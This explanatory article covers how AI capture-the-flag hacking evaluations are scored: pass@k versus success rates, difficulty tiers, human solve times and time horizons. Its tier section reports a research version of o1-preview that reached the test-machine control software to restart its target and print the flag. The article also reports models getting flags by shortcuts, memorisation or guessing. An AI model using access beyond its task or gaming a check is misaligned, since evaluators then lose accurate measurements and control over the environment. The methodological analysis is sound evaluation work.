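# Difficulty tiers and averages in reports of AI capture-the-flag results

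## What a capture-the-flag result contains

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking puzzle in which the solver must recover a secret text string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program, website or file. AI developers and government institutes run models on sets of these challenges to measure how well they can attack computer systems. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports that o3, given 12 attempts at each challenge, completed 89% of the high-school-level challenges, 68% of the collegiate-level ones and 59% of the professional-level ones.

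The plain mean of those three results is 72%, which treats each level as equally important. Counting every challenge equally could give anything between 59% and 89%, depending on how many challenges were at each level, and OpenAI gave only the total, "over 100". A reader worried about serious attacks might ignore the easier levels and quote only the 59%. All of these figures also depend on the 12 attempts. With one attempt per challenge, the percentages would almost certainly be lower, but the published figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

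These figures are out of date. Leading models have since saturated suites of this kind, meaning that they all score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired its internal CTF suite in September 2026 for this reason. Harder tests have replaced it, but evaluators still face the same choices in reducing many attempts to a few percentages.

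### The challenge and the flag

CTFs began as contests between people. The hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely recognised one in 1996, and in one common format teams solve stand-alone puzzles for points. Many of the suites used to test AI models reuse these puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 of them, taken from four professional competitions. In one, the solver receives the source code of a website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The site's makers have accidentally left a username and password in the source code, and the part of the program that checks the one-time code contains a mistake. The solver needs to notice both errors to log in and find the flag, a short line of text that begins with an abbreviation of the competition's name.

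OpenAI drew its challenges from five categories, which are roughly the usual ones:

- web exploitation, where the solver attacks a vulnerable online service;
- reverse engineering, where the solver works out how a supplied program functions;
- binary and network exploitation ("pwn" to its practitioners), where the solver finds inputs that make a running program misbehave;
- cryptography, where encryption guards the flag;
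- a miscellaneous remainder.

Many suites add forensics, the recovery of evidence from files and recorded network traffic.

Capture-the-flag challenges appeal to evaluators largely because they are easy to grade. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2024) pointed out in an update on its testing that the flag is the same fixed text each time someone solves the challenge, so a program can check it and no expert has to judge whether an answer would have worked. AISI also noted that the solutions to recycled puzzles may be in a model's training data, so it wrote ten private challenges.

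Evaluators measure this skill because it is dual-use. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help an intruder get in, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives both uses as the purpose of its cyber tests. CTF scores can also affect the conditions on which a company releases a model. OpenAI compared o3's results with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and concluded that o3 fell short of the "High" level in cybersecurity, partly because it had not done well enough on the professional-level challenges. The framework required no report on safeguards for models below that level.

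A capture-the-flag (CTF) result is evidence about the components of an attack rather than about whole attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's expert-level challenges 73% of the time, but completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

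### The table behind the percentages

The raw result of a CTF evaluation is a table. Each row is a challenge, and the rows together make up the suite. Each column is an attempt, one independent run of the model on a challenge, and each cell records whether the run recovered the flag. The invented table below has six challenges in three difficulty tiers (groups of challenges judged to need a similar level of human skill), with five attempts at each challenge. A 1 marks a recovered flag.

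| Challenge | Difficulty tier | Attempts 1–5 | Success rate | pass@3 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (web) | High-school | 1 1 1 1 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B (cryptography) | High-school | 1 1 0 1 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| C (miscellaneous) | High-school | 1 0 1 0 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| D (reverse engineering) | Collegiate | 0 1 0 0 1 | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| E (web) | Collegiate | 0 0 1 0 0 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
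| F (pwn) | Professional | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real tables have the same shape but are larger. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), each model attempted each of 70 tasks 5 times, for a total of 350 cells per model, and AISI reported these as average success rates at four difficulty levels. Only 8 tasks were expert-level, so each model's expert figure averages 40 cells. OpenAI ran o3 on each of its 100-odd challenges 16 times and published three percentages from more than 1,600 cells.

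Individual results leave out information even before they are averaged. A 0 means that the model failed within a budget, and budgets differ widely. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt in that comparison, and 50 million per attempt when it tested Mythos Preview on its harder levels. A 0 also doesn't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that got nowhere close. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke each challenge into steps and gave partial credit. When they led OpenAI's o1-preview through the steps, it recovered the flag in 10% of the challenges but got 46.8% of the steps right.

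A 1 is also less reliable than it looks, because it shows only that the submitted text matched the flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They checked whether the logs showed the model exploiting the target before the flag appeared. Depending on the benchmark, this was true of only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. In other cases, the flag was exposed in the files, or the model remembered it from training or guessed it. When they counted only flags with an observed attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17% to 23% and the ranking of the models changed. This stricter count also leaves out some legitimate solutions. Human reviewers looked at 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning and found that the model had properly worked out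 115 of them there, but the stricter score gives no credit for those. To guard against one shortcut, OpenAI published only the runs in which o3 could not browse the web for answers.

### Summarising over attempts

An evaluator turns the table into a published figure in two steps, first combining the attempts in each row into a score for that challenge, then combining those scores across challenges. The simplest row score is the success rate, the share of attempts that recovered the flag. Challenge D has two successes in five attempts, so its success rate is 40%.

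The alternative is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the challenges. The usual way of calculating it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The evaluator makes n attempts, at least as many as k, counts the c successes, and computes for each challenge

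pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. For challenge D there are ten ways to choose three attempts out of five, and just one of them picks out the three failures, so pass@3 is 90%. With k = 1 the formula gives back the success rate, which is why reports often call the average success rate pass@1.

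The number of tries allowed per problem, k, can affect a score more than the choice of model. Codex solved 28.8% of its programming problems with one try per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues show one problem that the model solved about once in 200 tries. That problem counts as about 0.5% solved at pass@1 and roughly 39% solved at pass@100.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. If an evaluator let the model read notes from its third attempt during its fourth, the attempts would no longer be independent and the result would measure something else.

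OpenAI described o3's figure as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is an attempt), from 16 attempts per challenge. Under the standard formula, a challenge that o3 solved once in those 16 attempts, a success rate of 6%, would count as 75% solved. Two successes would make it 95%. The published 59% for professional challenges could therefore come from models with very different average success rates. If o3 could solve 59% of the challenges every time and the rest never, its average success rate would also be 59%. If it had the same small chance on every professional challenge, about one in fourteen per attempt, pass@12 would still be 59%, but its average success rate would be 7%. The actual average lies somewhere between the two, and it can't be determined without the table of results for each challenge.

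There is a decent case for pass@k in capture-the-flag tests, because the flag itself shows which attempt worked and a patient attacker can often keep trying. Chen and colleagues point out that the metric amounts to letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k tries, which a programmer who wants one good suggestion doesn't have. The case is weaker where failed attempts have consequences. Defenders may notice a botched intrusion, and evaluations tend to leave this out; AISI says that in its own simulated networks, models face no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. For someone who needs to know how dependable a model is, the success rate is a better guide, or even the share of challenges solved on every attempt, which is one in six in the invented table.

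The two summaries can also rank models differently. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with three problems and two sets of success rates: 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. The first set leads by 53% to 13% at pass@1, but the second leads by about 84% to 67% at 20 attempts. The first falls behind because two of its problems are nearly always solved and one almost never is, and extra attempts hardly help with either kind.

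Some reports give both summaries. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in one suite at least once, and that the average success rate on another suite rose from 27% to 59%. That 59% is hardly comparable with o3's, because it is an average over single attempts and the tasks were different.

### Summarising over challenges

Once each challenge has a score, the evaluator can publish an average for each tier, as OpenAI did after its in-house expert sorted the challenges by the skill they required. To produce one overall rate, the evaluator must decide how much each challenge counts. A task-weighted average counts every challenge equally, so tiers with more challenges have more influence. A tier-weighted average counts every tier equally, whatever its size. A time-weighted score gives more weight to challenges that took people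 longer, measured for instance by the fastest team's time in the original competition. The following figures, calculated from the invented table, leave out the time-weighted score because it needs human times.

| Summary over challenges | Success rate | pass@3 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school tier | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Collegiate tier | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| Professional tier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
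| Task-weighted average | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Tier-weighted average | 37% | 58% | 67% |

Overall scores of 37% and 83% are both correct for the same thirty attempts. A reader who sees only the 83% can't tell that the model never solved the one professional challenge.

The o3 system card contains a real example of a total hiding differences between tiers. Besides OpenAI's own tests, it reports tests by Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, which gave both o3 and the smaller o4-mini 36 offensive challenges. Each model solved 23 of them, or 64%. o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy challenges and 7 of the 13 medium ones, while o4-mini solved 14 easy and 9 medium. Neither solved any of the 4 hard ones. A customer choosing between the two models might care about the difference on medium challenges. An official asking whether either model could help a skilled attacker would look first at the hard-tier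 results, which the 64% total doesn't show.

Before quoting a percentage, anyone who writes or judges a report of this kind has to work out which way of summarizing the table suits the intended reader, and what that summary will leave out.

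## Sorting challenges into difficulty tiers

A model's score on professional-level challenges depends partly on who decided which challenges belong in that tier. The four main ways evaluators assign a tier are copying the label of the competition a challenge came from, asking an expert how much skill it takes, estimating how much experience a person would need, and scoring it against a written rubric.

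### Labels from the competition

Most CTF organisers have an audience in mind, such as school pupils, university students or professionals. An evaluator who collects challenges from all three kinds of competition can use the audiences as difficulty tiers without rating each challenge. Anyone can check the labels, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of adjusting them to suit a model.

But the label describes a whole competition. Organisers want most teams to solve something, so a contest for professionals often includes warm-up puzzles. A student contest may also include a puzzle that nobody solves. Zhang and colleagues call all 40 Cybench challenges professional-level, but the fastest human team on one of them needed two minutes, and the fastest on another needed almost 25 hours. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), reuses 38 of the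 same challenges in a larger collection and rates the easiest of them "very easy", a level meant for beginners and high-school students.

Organisers often grade their own challenges too. NYU CTF Bench, a suite drawn from the CSAW student competition, keeps the points (1 to 500) that the challenge writers assigned. Points give more detail than one label per contest, but a puzzle worth 300 points in one contest may be worth 100 in another. Irregular objects in *Introducing SOLVE* that points don't make challenges from different sources comparable.

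### An expert's judgment

The names of OpenAI's high-school, collegiate and professional tiers suggest who a competition was meant for, but its 2024 system cards don't explain how it assigned challenges to tiers. Starting with the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025), the cards state that the tiers reflect the level of knowledge and skill each challenge requires, as judged by OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert.

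OpenAI adds a written rule that the solution to every collegiate and professional challenge must chain two or more exploitation steps and require more than copying a textbook example. In the *o1 System Card* (September 2024), OpenAI waived this rule for the high-school tier, which it did not use in its risk evaluations. By 2025, most of the high-school challenges also met the rule.

An expert who studies the challenge can spot a warm-up puzzle from a professional contest and move it to a lower tier. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that judgment, because the chaining rule applies equally to the collegiate and professional tiers and OpenAI hasn't published what separates them. The rule also doesn't guarantee much difficulty. The login page described earlier, with its leaked password and faulty check of one-time codes, would probably satisfy it.

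Experts are also likely to rate a challenge's difficulty by the solution they know about. OpenAI describes a challenge whose makers expected solvers to use an advanced form of Python reflection, in which a program inspects its own workings. A model solved it with a simple technique that the makers had apparently never considered. The public solution guides show only the advanced technique, so an expert relying on them would have overestimated the challenge's difficulty.

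### Years of experience

AISI defines four levels, from technical non-expert (or novice) to expert, by the skill and experience a person would need to complete the task. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires ten years or more.

Labels like "expert-level" are useful to officials with no background in security. When AISI reported that in 2025 it had tested the first model able to complete an expert-level task, these officials could see roughly what had changed without knowing anything about the tasks.

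However, years of experience are a rough measure of skill. A gifted student may be better at breaking ciphers than someone who has defended networks for a decade and never broken one. A model that completes a task labelled as needing ten years' experience has matched an expert on that task, but readers may wrongly take the label as evidence that the model can do the rest of the expert's job.

CAIBench uses personas instead of years. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues define five levels:

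- very easy, for beginners or high-school students who are just starting in cybersecurity;
- easy, for novices who know the basic concepts;
- medium, for university students, both undergraduate and graduate;
- hard, for working professionals such as penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems;
- very hard, for an elite of advanced researchers and top competitors.

Personas are easy to picture, but they equate skill with education or career stage, and a strong student team can beat working professionals. Personas also give raters little to check, so two raters could agree on every detail of a challenge and still disagree about whether an undergraduate could solve it.

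### A scoring rubric

Irregular, which tested o3 under its earlier name of Pattern Labs, developed a rubric called SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits). A rater who already knows the flaw and the intended solution scores the challenge from 0 to 10 on each of four components:

- code analysis: how much code there is, how readable it is and how much of it an attacker can reach;
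- vulnerability discovery: how complicated the flaws are, how many kinds there are and how widely they spread through the code;
- exploit development: how hard the attack is to write and deliver, and how many techniques it needs;
- expert knowledge: how much the solver must know about a special area such as cryptography.

A formula combines the four scores into a total close to the highest of them. This makes sense because one serious obstacle is enough to stop a solver. Irregular then divides the scale into bands.

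| SOLVE score | Level | Who can usually solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced security researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert security researcher |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top research skills |

In describing its testing platform, Irregular includes a "strawman" tier below easy for tasks that only check whether a model can follow simple instructions.

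A rubric can also put a number on the chaining that OpenAI treats as a yes-or-no matter. Irregular, in *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026), extended the system to whole attacks. It combines n scores, c₁ to cₙ, as follows:

combined score = ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Scores of 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2, and two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation modelled on the Russian espionage group APT29. No step scores above 3.4, so each would be easy on its own, but the whole operation scores 5.4, which is medium. That total includes 0.8 points for planning and coordination, but the operation would still be medium without them.

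Irregular compared SOLVE scores with human results on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It measured the fit with R², which is 1 when two quantities have a perfect straight-line relationship. SOLVE scores had an R² of 0.79 with the organisers' difficulty labels, 0.83 with the number of teams that solved a challenge and 0.72 with the first-solve time, with the last two on logarithmic scales. Those two human measures had an R² of 0.88 with each other, so SOLVE scores could hardly have matched either much better.

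That is a good result for a method that doesn't need a competition. But Irregular picked the 16 challenges to cover a wide range of difficulty. Sorting challenges into tiers depends on finer decisions, such as whether a challenge should score 6.8 or 7.1, which are harder than telling a beginner's puzzle from a very hard one.

The rubric has other limits, most of which Irregular acknowledges. Raters must study each challenge closely, and different experts may give different scores. The original version doesn't cover forensics, closed-source websites or simulated network attacks. Irregular's platform still uses SOLVE scores to sort a set that includes network attacks, so some of those tiers must have been based on looser judgment. SOLVE+ covers more of these skills.

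### One word, several levels

Side by side, the four schemes look easier to match up than they are.

| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-school, collegiate, professional | In-house expert's view of the skill required |
| AISI | Four, from technical non-expert to expert | Human skill and experience required |
| Irregular | Strawman, easy, medium, hard, expert | SOLVE score |
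| CAIBench | Very easy, easy, medium, hard, very hard | Kind of person the challenge suits |

A "hard" challenge is suitable for a working professional in CAIBench but for an expert researcher in Irregular's SOLVE, where an experienced researcher should manage a medium one. A model that solves half the hard challenges in CAIBench may therefore have done no better than one that solves half of Irregular's medium challenges. The meaning of "expert" also varies. By Irregular's definitions, an expert can solve hard challenges, and expert challenges are meant to test even top specialists. AISI's expert level starts at about ten years' experience, which could cover both of those Irregular tiers. A writer who quotes a tier score should include the tier's definition, and shouldn't compare scores from two schemes just because the labels match.

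### Checking whether scores fall as tiers rise

If tiers reflect difficulty, a model's score should fall from each tier to the next harder one. Evaluators can check this with numbers they already have. The check compares tiers within one model's results, so it works even if the suite or the number of attempts changes between reports. It is less useful when a model solves almost everything or almost nothing.

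OpenAI published enough figures to run the check on several models. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) covers 172 challenges with ten attempts at each, and the later cards cover "over a hundred" with 12 attempts. The September 2024 card has results for a near-final version of o1-preview and for the final one. That December, OpenAI (2024) published new figures for o1-preview and the first ones for o1. The *o3-mini System Card* followed in January 2025.

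| Model | Card | High-school | Collegiate | Professional | From collegiate to professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Rises |
| o1-preview (near-final) | Sept 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | Rises |
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% | Rises |
| o1-preview (final) | Sept 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% | Rises |
| o1-preview (new figures) | Dec 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% | Falls |
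| o1 | Dec 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Ties |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Ties |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Falls |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% | Falls |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Falls |

Models always score higher on the high-school tier than on the collegiate tier, by at least 19 percentage points. The order of the upper two tiers is much less consistent. Models score higher on the professional tier than on the collegiate tier four times, the same twice, and lower four times. Until early 2025, a reader had little reason to believe that OpenAI's professional challenges were harder for a model than its collegiate ones.

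OpenAI gave two reasons for the odd results in September. The professional tier was much larger and more varied than the collegiate tier, and most of the models' solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers hadn't foreseen.

A larger tier makes a score of exactly zero less likely, even though size alone doesn't raise the expected score. OpenAI didn't publish the tier sizes, but suppose one tier had 20 challenges and another had 60, and o1-preview had a 7.3% chance of solving each challenge in either tier. It would score zero about 22% of the time on the smaller tier and about 1% of the time on the larger one. So the collegiate zeros could be partly bad luck. The four zeros are weaker evidence against luck than four independent results would be, since similar models tend to fail on the same challenges.

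The December figures also suggest that the zeros had little to do with difficulty. The collegiate score for o1-preview went from 0% to 25%, and the check went from a fail to a pass. OpenAI wrote that its results differed "slightly" from the earlier ones because of an updated evaluation methodology, but a 25-point rise is large, and it suggests that the way OpenAI ran the September test had lowered the collegiate score. Faulty challenges can have the same effect. In January OpenAI said it had updated a few challenges over time, under 10% of the suite, to fix startup problems and other bugs. Eight broken challenges would be 8% of a suite of 100 but 40% of a tier of 20.

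Mislabelled challenges are another likely cause. If 5 of the 40 challenges in a professional tier are easy, a model that can't solve any of the hard ones can still score 12.5%, which is about what o1 got. An unforeseen shortcut has the same effect, because it makes the challenge easier than its tier implies, for people as well as models. Allowing 12 attempts makes this worse, since the model needs to find the shortcut only once.

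A model can sometimes get a flag by a route unrelated to the challenge's difficulty tier. In one run, a research version of o1-preview found that its target had failed to start because of a bug. It then found that it could reach the software controlling the test machines, used that software to start a new copy of the target with a command to print the flag, and read the flag in the logs.

The tiers might also reflect difficulty for people but not for models. A model may know an obscure fact about a cipher that most people learn only after years in the field, because the fact was in its training data, yet fail at something a student does easily. Irregular first presented SOLVE as a measure of the challenge alone, regardless of who attempts it, but acknowledged that difficulty might differ between humans and models. SOLVE+ rates difficulty for humans because, according to Irregular, difficulty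 for models is "a less established concept".

OpenAI's figures weakly suggest such a divergence. Bad labels alone should produce similar patterns in models with similar overall ability, but o3-mini scored 21% on both upper tiers, while GPT-4.5, whose results came out a month later, dropped from 16% to 2%. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering, so perhaps that helped more on the professional challenges. This is only one pair of models on tiers of unknown size, and I wouldn't be surprised if a handful of challenges explained the difference.

 

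An evaluator with the full table of results can usually tell these causes apart. If every model solves the same few professional challenges, those challenges are probably mislabelled or have a shortcut, and the evaluator can tell which from the logs. If different models solve different ones, chance is the more likely explanation. If the solved challenges are mostly in one category, such as cryptography, the models probably have a strength that the tiers don't reflect.

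By April 2025 both new models passed, with a drop of 14 points between the upper tiers for o4-mini and 9 points for o3. Irregular's easy, medium and hard tiers also passed in its tests of the same two models, described earlier. A pass shows only that the tiers are in a sensible order for that model. A professional tier can pass even if none of its challenges would be hard for a professional.

### A procedure for assigning tiers

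Most of these problems are cheap to prevent if the evaluator deals with them before testing starts.

1. Write the criteria down, with an example for each level. Irregular does this in SOLVE+ with reference tables. For the breadth of reconnaissance, a 0 means that the solver receives the exact address to attack, and a 10 means a hardened target with active measures against snooping. The criteria should tell raters to judge the easiest solution they can find, whatever the makers intended. Raters should also judge the challenge exactly as the model will receive it, because a hint or access to the source code can change the difficulty.

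2. Have two people rate every challenge separately, and publish how often they agree. Simple agreement can flatter the raters, since they would sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, (p − q) / (1 − q), where p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters put 40% of challenges in the bottom tier, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top, chance alone gives 36% agreement. Observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Irregular requires a peer review of its scores, which is a useful safeguard, but a reviewer who has seen the first score may drift towards it.

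3. Publish the number of challenges in each tier and at least one example from each. Without the sizes, a reader can't tell whether 0% means none of 5 or none of 50. Evaluators who worry about leaking a private suite into training data can publish a retired challenge.

4. Fix the tiers before any model attempts the challenges, as Irregular does. Otherwise it is too easy to improve the scores by moving challenges around. In the invented table earlier, the high-school average is 80% and the collegiate average is 30%. Moving challenge C, with its 60% success rate, from the high-school tier to the collegiate tier raises the averages to 90% and 40%, although the model has solved nothing new. If a shortcut comes to light after testing, the evaluator should leave the challenge where it was, disclose the shortcut, and give the tier's score with and without that challenge.

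## Using human solve times to order and weight challenges

Difficulty tiers depend on someone's judgment. Human solve times replace part of that judgment with a measurement and place challenges on a scale of minutes rather than in three or four groups. Evaluators can use the times to report the hardest challenge a model solved, give harder challenges more weight in an overall score, or estimate a time horizon, the human solve time at which the model's chance of success drops to a stated level. All three results depend on whose times the evaluators used and when timing began.

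### How Cybench got its times

Each of Cybench's 40 challenges has a first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. Teams have good reason to hurry because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the first to solve a challenge earns extra points or a prize, and some prestige. But the organisers kept their records in different ways, so Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct many of the times.

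| Competition | Challenges | Where the solve time came from | When the clock started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | Leaderboard entries of eight teams | Start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | Automatic chat announcements | Release of the challenge |
| Glacier | 9 | Automatic chat announcements | Start of the competition |
| HKCert | 2 | Organisers' own chat messages | Start of the competition, or a presumed release time |

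Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, supplied the largest group of challenges. The leaderboard for its 2024 Cyber Apocalypse contest showed when each team solved each challenge but didn't list first-solve times. Zhang and colleagues copied by hand the timestamps of the eight teams that had solved everything, subtracted the contest's start time, and kept the shortest of the eight results for each challenge. Almost 4,500 teams took part, so one of the others may have solved a challenge sooner.

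The two HKCert times needed more guesswork. One is for the login page described earlier. The organisers announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest that four teams had solved it. They had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark, without saying which ones. Zhang and colleagues assumed the login page was in that wave because the organisers had labelled it "easy", so they recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the right figure is 292 minutes.

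### What the clock gets wrong

A first-solve time can be much longer than the work took. If the clock starts with the competition, a team that spends 10 minutes on one puzzle and then solves another in 30 gets a time of 40 minutes for the second. Similarly, if a player switches between three puzzles, the time for each can include work on the other two. Taking the shortest of eight times helps, because some team probably tackled each puzzle early. It helps least with hard puzzles, which most teams leave until they have collected the easy points. Cybench's longest challenge has a first-solve time of almost 25 hours, and it's unlikely that anyone worked on it that long without a break.

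A first-solve time can also be much shorter than the work would take most people. The winners are often specialists who have seen similar puzzles before, and several teammates may work on one puzzle together, so a solve time of one hour can represent three or four hours of labour. A larger field also tends to shorten the time, since the fastest of 4,500 teams will usually be quicker than the fastest of the 831 that entered Glacier on the same puzzle.

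Competitors race to solve easy challenges, so those times are probably too short for an ordinary professional, while the longest times probably include a lot of waiting. These errors may make the range of Cybench's times, a factor of 747 from shortest to longest, wider than that of the underlying work.

None of this matters much for ordering challenges, because the order only needs to be roughly right. Zhang and colleagues found that first-solve time predicted difficulty for models well. Between them, their eight models solved 73% of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, but without hints they solved none with longer times. OpenAI's tiers were worse at predicting which challenges models would fail, as models sometimes scored higher on professional challenges than on collegiate ones.

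### The hardest challenge solved

The easiest way to use human solve times is to report the longest one among the challenges a model solved. In Cybench's 2024 results, this was 11 minutes for four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and 9 minutes for the other four. Models have since saturated Cybench. The measure is appealing because most people can picture a puzzle that takes a good team 11 minutes, whereas a success rate of 17.5% means little to someone who doesn't know the suite. It also described these models fairly, because they solved no challenges with longer times.

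The human solve time of the hardest challenge a model solved is a coarse measure. The eight models had success rates from 5% to 17.5%, but their hardest solved challenges had only two different solve times. A suite with no challenges between 11 and 30 minutes can't measure improvement within that range. Because a single success sets the figure, extra attempts can raise it but never lower it.

This measure also depends on the accuracy of one human time. When Zhang and colleagues guided the models through each challenge step by step, the human time for the hardest challenge GPT-4o solved rose from 11 minutes to 52. That challenge was the login page, and its time depended on the researchers' guess about when the organisers released it. With a different guess, they would have reported almost five hours instead of 52 minutes.

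The longest human solve time among a model's solved challenges is a more reliable measure if the evaluator counts a challenge as solved only when the model succeeds in at least half of, say, ten attempts. It also helps to publish the model's failures on challenges with shorter solve times, because a model that solves one two-hour challenge but fails half of the five-minute ones isn't working at a two-hour level.

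### Weighting the score by time

A time-weighted score uses every challenge instead of just the hardest one solved. If s₁ to sₙ are the success rates on n challenges and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, then

score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary task-weighted average. The weights can instead be the human solve times or their logarithms. In the invented example below, a model gets one attempt at each of four challenges and solves the three shortest.

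| Human time | Solved? | Equal weight | Logarithm of minutes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Yes | 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 20 minutes | Yes | 1 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 60 minutes | Yes | 1 | 4.1 | 60 |
| 1,200 minutes | No | 1 | 7.1 | 1,200 |
| Score | | 75% | 55% | 7% |

The 7% means that the model did 85 of the 1,285 minutes of human work in the four challenges. That would be useful for estimating how much of a security team's workload a model could take over. But the 20-hour challenge has 93% of the weight, so the score depends mostly on whether the model solved that one challenge. A model that solved only that challenge would score 93%, with a plain success rate of 25%. And if the times are first-solve times, the longest ones, which carry the most weight, are likely to be the least accurate.

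Weighting challenges by the logarithm of human solve time is a compromise between weighting them equally and weighting them in proportion to time. Each doubling of the time adds the same amount to the weight, so a 20-hour challenge counts about four times as much as a five-minute one, instead of 240 times. Zhang and colleagues chose logarithmic weights for Cybench because its first-solve times are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The weighting lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 8.38% and GPT-4o's from 12.5% to 6.47%.

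No model overtook another when the challenges were weighted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models being generalists, since those that solved harder challenges also solved more challenges overall. Weighting did break a tie among three models that had each solved 7.5% of the challenges. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a weighted score of 3.76%, compared with 3.05% for Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of score might diverge for a specialised agent that solves a few extremely hard challenges but lacks breadth.

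A score weighted by the logarithm of human solve time depends on the unit of time, unlike a score weighted by the time itself. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. In the example, the score is 55% with the four human times in minutes, 65% in seconds and about 610% in hours. The score in hours exceeds 100% because the logarithm of any time under an hour is negative. In minutes, a one-minute challenge has a weight of zero. A report that gives a log-weighted score has to state the unit, and two such scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

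### How a time horizon works

A weighted score still depends on the task mix, so adding easy challenges to a suite raises the score. A time horizon is meant to avoid this by estimating how a model's chance of solving a task changes with the time a human takes to solve it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in 2025 with software tasks, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

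The evaluator first gives every challenge a human time and runs the model on all of them. The next step is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place students and questions on a common scale of ability and difficulty. METR's contribution was to let the human time stand in for difficulty. If t is the human time, the model's chance of success is

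p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

The fitting procedure chooses the two numbers h and b that best match the successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, b, describes how quickly success falls away as challenges get longer. This is easier to see in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

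p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

Doubling the human solve time halves the model's odds of solving a challenge if the slope is 1, and cuts them to a quarter if the slope is 2. With the steeper slope, the model goes from reliably solving challenges to almost never solving them over a fairly narrow range of human times. If the slope is near zero, human time is a poor predictor of which challenges the model will fail.

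The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and setting (h / t)^b equal to 4 gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, half when the slope is 2, and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5.

The four-challenge example isn't enough to find a horizon. The model succeeded at 60 minutes and failed at 1,200, so a very steep curve that crosses 50% anywhere between those times fits the results perfectly. The 50% horizon could be anywhere from just over one hour to almost twenty. To narrow that range, the evaluator needs more attempts, and ideally some challenges that take people between one and twenty hours.

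Suppose that after many attempts, the success rates on the four challenges are 94%, 80%, 57% and 6%. A curve with a 50% horizon of 80 minutes and a slope of 1 passes through all four. The model's 80% horizon is then 20 minutes, and a headline could use either horizon.

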